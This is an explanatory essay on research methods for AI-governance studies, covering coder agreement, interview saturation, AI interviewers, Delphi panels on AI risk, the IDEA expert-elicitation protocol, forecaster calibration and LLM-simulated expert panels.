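| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 25 |

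They agree on 20 of 25 transcripts, or 0.80. If each coder had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, they would have agreed on yes with probability 15/25 × 14/25 and on no with probability 10/25 × 11/25. These add up to 0.512. Then:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.512) ÷ (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.59 is moderate by a common rule of thumb. But the sample is only 25 transcripts, so the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.27 to 0.91.

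Kappa can also mislead when nearly everyone holds the same view. If both coders had marked 20 transcripts yes and disagreed on the other five, with one coder marking three of them yes and the other marking the remaining two yes, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would be about −0.11. Researchers should publish the table as well as the statistic and discuss the disagreements, since five out of 25 often mean that the category needs a clearer definition.

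Some researchers, including Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, reject agreement scores altogether and treat coding as interpretation. Three of them coded six interviews together, coded the rest independently, and settled differences through discussion, keeping a record of how the codes changed. Wei and colleagues had two people code independently and two others resolve disagreements, but reported only that agreement was very high. Discussion is enough for a study that presents a range of arguments, but when a study reports that 17 of 25 people hold a view, readers need to know how likely a second coder would be to reach the same count.

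### Every count needs a denominator

Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants (68%) expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research models for internal use. In their results, they write that 20 participants clearly addressed the question, of whom 10 (50%) expected this, 4 expected public release and 6 had mixed views. The two figures may use different definitions, but counting all 6 mixed answers as expecting internal use would still give only 16.

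The abstract also lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often. In the results, it appears in 6 transcripts, compared with 18 for the amplification of other risks and 17 for the worry that society will not adapt in time. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, while the results mention five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits, often without being asked.

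A researcher can prevent most of this confusion by reporting how many people were asked the question, how many gave a clear answer, and how many gave each answer. If interviewees raised a point without being asked, the number who mentioned it is only a minimum for the number who agree with it.

### When to stop interviewing

Klymenko and colleagues followed a stopping rule known as saturation. Wei and colleagues defend their 17 interviews partly by noting that other studies reached saturation with similar or smaller numbers. This makes 17 a plausible number but doesn't show that their own interviews had stopped producing new ideas.

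Counting new codes is a better way to decide when to stop interviewing. If the first eight interviews produce 40 codes and the next three add two, that is 5% new material, and a researcher who set 5% as the limit in advance can stop. Each group should be counted separately, since academics may have run out of new arguments while lab staff have not. If the codes are very broad, such as "risk" for every worry, the second interview will add nothing and saturation will appear too early.

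### AI interviewers

AI systems can now also conduct the interviews. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used a customised version of ChatGPT to hold spoken interviews of 10 to 15 minutes about programming practices. Of the 66 people whose submissions they analysed, 60 felt comfortable and 59 would do it again. These figures leave out anyone who gave up partway, and the team did not record how many did.

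The follow-up questions were the weak point. Nineteen participants found them generic and 18 found them too shallow. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also received only an AI-written summary, not the transcript, so they could not check what participants had said.

When AI interviewers are used with lab staff, confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than the AI's interviewing skill. Participants in the study by Gheyi and colleagues used their own ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI may have kept the conversations. An Anthropic employee is unlikely to discuss a delayed release with a competitor's chatbot. Running a model on the researcher's own computer would remove that problem. Until a team has tested such a setup, AI interviewers are best used to try out a question guide or collect short, non-sensitive answers from many people.

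## Running a Delphi panel and checking its estimates

The organisers of a Delphi panel have to define terms and test questions before the first round, because they may not find out that someone has misunderstood a question until the answers are in, if they find out at all. An interviewer who notices a misunderstanding can explain the question and ask again. The organisers also have to decide in advance how they will combine the answers.

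### Three rounds on 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team belonged to the research group MIT FutureTech, published their definitions, data and the reasons for most of their choices, so their study is useful to follow step by step. They took their 24 risks from a list that team member Peter Slattery and others had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks.

They then wrote a severity scale with five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each level came with examples from ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud and found the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss too low, so the team raised it to $100 billion. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then had no level, because "severe" still stopped at $10 billion. The team knew about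 this gap but decided that adding a sixth level would overburden the panel.

Panellists spread 100 points across all five levels, so somebody who mainly expected moderate harm could put 60 points on "substantial" and still put 10 on "catastrophic". They did this twice for each risk, once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The team deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short and concedes that experts may have imagined different policies.

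The first round ran in September 2025. In October, panellists saw one another's anonymised comments and histograms of the group's answers, and could revise their ratings. They did the same in November with the October results. For at least some questions, an AI-generated summary appeared above the comments. Organisers who use such summaries should check them carefully, since many panellists will read nothing else. The forms were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest choice. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds, a very good rate for such a long survey.

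### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means here

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are not equally bad and that panellists may have had different ones in mind. They also mention forecasting tournaments that produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because those tournaments used a much stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths.

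Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, and that result depends on the smallest group of raters in the study. Some of the 18 risks are also close to the 10% threshold. False information scored 12.8% under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

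Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The figures summarise the beliefs of panellists who were specialists in AI risk but had no proven record as forecasters. MIT's public summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful in one heading, which states that the 18 risks "carry" this probability.

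The team also warns against reading the results as the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. That chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure, if a single event caused every catastrophe. The panel's figures imply that, on average, at least 1.8 of the 24 categories (18 × 0.10) will reach catastrophe by September 2030, however closely the risks are linked. One event can count in several categories, but the forecast is still startling, and readers who find it implausible have a reason to doubt the individual percentages.

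### Means and medians

Those percentages are means, but Gordon recommends medians. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The 60% estimate accounts for 12 of those 16.4 points. A study that reported the mean would place this risk well above a 10% threshold, although only one of the five experts did.

A decision-maker who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 16.4%, because ignoring the fifth expert means assuming that the fifth expert is wrong. The median is better for describing what a typical panellist thinks. Researchers should publish both, along with the individual answers. Because Saeri and colleagues released their data, anyone can count how many of the 18 risks would stay above 10% using medians.

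### A second round without revision

Ojanen and colleagues, by contrast, let new people join the second round of their European policy Delphi, so 7 of that round's 19 respondents had not answered the first questionnaire. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round, and most of the second-round questions were new. They did this because the first round had produced too much material to send back in full and because, in their view, a policy Delphi need not reach agreement.

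A policy Delphi depends on panellists answering one another's arguments. In this study, respondents could not revise their first-round answers after reading why others disagreed, so it is closer to two linked surveys and its results are best read that way. Some are still informative. In the first round, 86% of respondents thought robust global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Separate questions about desirability and probability were enough to find that gap without a second round.

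Respondents struggled to rank lists in which several options seemed equally important, so in the second questionnaire the team asked them to rate each option separately.

### Consensus depends on the rule

A consensus criterion is the rule for when a panel's answers count as agreement. Suppose 50 people rate AI developers' responsibility for a risk from 1 to 5. One person answers 2, five answer 3, 24 answer 4 and 20 answer 5. The median is 4. Of the 50 ratings, 49 (98%) are within one point of the median, 24 (48%) equal it, and 44 (88%) are 4 or 5.

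| Rule | Requirement | Verdict on the 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, methods section | At least 90% within one point of the median, and over 60% on it | No consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues, supplement | At least 90% within one point of the median, and over 50% on it | No consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues, figure captions | At least 90% within one point of the median | Consensus |
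| Ojanen and colleagues | Over 80% on two neighbouring answers | High consensus |

The MIT paper states its consensus rule in three different ways, and the differences affect how strongly the data support one of its findings. Saeri and colleagues report that 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones, and conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. But if the median is 5 on a five-point scale, more than half the answers must be 5, so those ratings always meet the "over 50%" condition. Ratings with a median of 3 may not meet it. Under the version in the captions, the contrast would be stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion, since a median of 3 allows three different answers and a median of 5 only two.

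The European rule also produces odd results. When asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models, 41% of respondents chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint. Ojanen and colleagues add these together and label the result high consensus, although half of those people took no side. They also label the panel's rejection of industry self-regulation high consensus at exactly 80%, but their stated rule requires more than 80%. With about 20 respondents, one changed answer moves the total by about five points.

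Organisers can avoid most of these problems by setting one rule before the first round and publishing the full spread of ratings. They also need a separate rule for when to stop. If half a panel answers 1 and half answers 5, and nobody changes their answer after reading the other side's reasons, another round is unlikely to help, and organisers can report the disagreement as the result.

### The IDEA protocol

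A risk model needs probabilities and quantities, so ratings on a five-point scale are not enough. Demand for such models is growing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the obstacles.

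The IDEA protocol is a form of structured expert elicitation, meaning a fixed procedure for drawing numerical judgments and their uncertainty from experts. It grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe its four steps:

- Investigate: experts study the questions and give private first estimates.
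- Discuss: they see everyone's estimates under code names, and a facilitator helps them compare evidence and sort out differences in how they read the question.
- Estimate: each expert gives a second private estimate.
- Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, usually by taking the mean.

The discussion is the main difference from a classic Delphi, where panellists exchange only written comments through the organisers. It is meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. They also advise holding back background data until after the first estimates, because people tend to stay close to any number they see.

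IDEA uses a four-part question to estimate quantities. For example, to estimate how many serious incidents AI companies will report to a regulator next year, the organisers ask each expert for the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true number lies between the first two. The organisers ask for the extremes first so that the expert considers both before settling on a best guess. For the probability of a single event, they drop the fourth part because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

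Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers rescale the intervals before comparing them. Suppose an expert answers 20, 45 and 30, with 60% confidence. To convert this to 80% confidence, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

lower end = 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 16.7

upper end = 30 + (45 − 30) × 80/60 = 50

The interval from 16.7 to 50 is an approximation, and an expert who disagrees with it can change it in the second round. Asking for a confidence level may still be useful even though it is then replaced. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence level.

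In one of their examples, discussion improved a group's estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts first gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14, so without the second round the organisers would have reported a number about 70 times too high.

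### A trial on AI and malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), mostly from the organisation SaferAI, used IDEA to study how AI test scores translate into real danger. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of creating malware, then showed the experts five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance if it had a language model that could solve that exercise but none of the harder ones.

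The team invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Two could not attend and two left halfway, so seven answered everything. The team then removed the answers of two participants who had misread the question. The published table for the fourth exercise contains only five final estimates.

Those five came from two separate discussion groups. The three people in group A gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, and both people in group B gave 33%. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of running a real attack. The overall mean of 48.2% matches neither group's view. The disagreement is more useful to policymakers than the mean because researchers could investigate it, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with realistic tasks.

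The trial also left out much of what makes IDEA effective. Participants had 15 minutes for each exercise: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Hemming and colleagues allow about two weeks for the first estimates alone when experts work remotely. Participants gave single numbers without upper or lower bounds. They also kept raising basic questions, such as how good the victim's defences were and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some felt inclined to give a higher number at each step because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and acknowledge most of these limits. Its list of things to fix is now much more valuable than its estimates, which concern models from 2024.

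### Are panels right?

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should occur. Researchers can't check calibration for most questions in AI governance, because the event is far in the future or depends on a policy that nobody has adopted. Sackman's complaint in the 1970s that Delphi was scientifically unvalidated still applies to these questions.

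Conformity can also distort a panel's estimates. In the malware trial, one member of group B first answered 75% on the easiest exercise, saw that the other two had answered 25% and 25.5%, and changed to 30%. This person may have realised that the question meant something else, or may not have wanted to stand out. The final figures would look the same either way. Organisers can learn more by publishing the first-round answers and asking people why they changed them. They could also show half the panel only the arguments and the other half both the arguments and the estimates. If the second half converges much more, its members are probably responding to the estimates rather than the arguments.

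The best available check on accuracy comes from forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on predictions the institute collected from 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They debated and updated their forecasts, so the exercise resembled a Delphi panel, though it wasn't one. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

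Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters a 2.3% chance. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four errors probably share a cause, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so researchers can't correct the forecasts by assuming that technology always moves faster than experts expect.

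The median forecast of the 2022 group was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. Anyone who publishes a panel's forecast should therefore print the extrapolated trend beside it.

Hemming and colleagues suggest testing experts on questions with known answers. Past accuracy helps identify good forecasters on similar questions, but it is much less helpful for catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of disaster by 2100. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This might suggest that their panel's figures are too high, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, so neither group's judgment can settle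 the question.

### Panels of language models

Language models can go through the same rounds in minutes. Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of their simulated experts on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since overtaken by newer models, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average score produced errors of 12 to 20 points.

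The uncertainty ranges were much worse, containing the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these are not calibrated confidence intervals, since the prompts asked for plausible ranges without fixing a confidence level. Reading them as 90% intervals would be badly misleading. The panels also contained less variety than their size suggests. In a replication of a ransomware study, five personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after seeing feedback. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Running several models is therefore better than adding more personas to one.

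The accuracy test used a single round, so it does not show that Delphi feedback improves the estimates. The task was also fairly easy, because the panel could see how similar systems had scored. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations within each task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. In spring 2026, professional forecasters still beat AI systems at predicting events that had not happened yet, in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to *FutureEval spring results*. Some studies have found that models match the best human forecasters, but they tested the models on past events, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome may have leaked into such tests.

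Simulated panels are good for exposing unclear questions. In the ransomware study, four of the five simulated experts on each model misread a question about ransom payments. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median. Murray and colleagues found misreadings in their own study only after the workshop, when all they could do was delete the answers.

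None of this shows that simulated panels work on policy questions. A question about a benchmark score has a right answer, and the scores of similar systems are strong evidence for it. If the question is whether licensing AI developers would reduce accidents, there may be no licensed developers to compare with and no result to check. Whether licensing would be worthwhile also depends on how people weigh safety against other goals, and a model's answer cannot replace the judgment of the regulators and companies the policy would affect. Ten personas might produce a convincing range of opinions about licensing, but a researcher would still have to ask real people to find out whether anyone holds those opinions.
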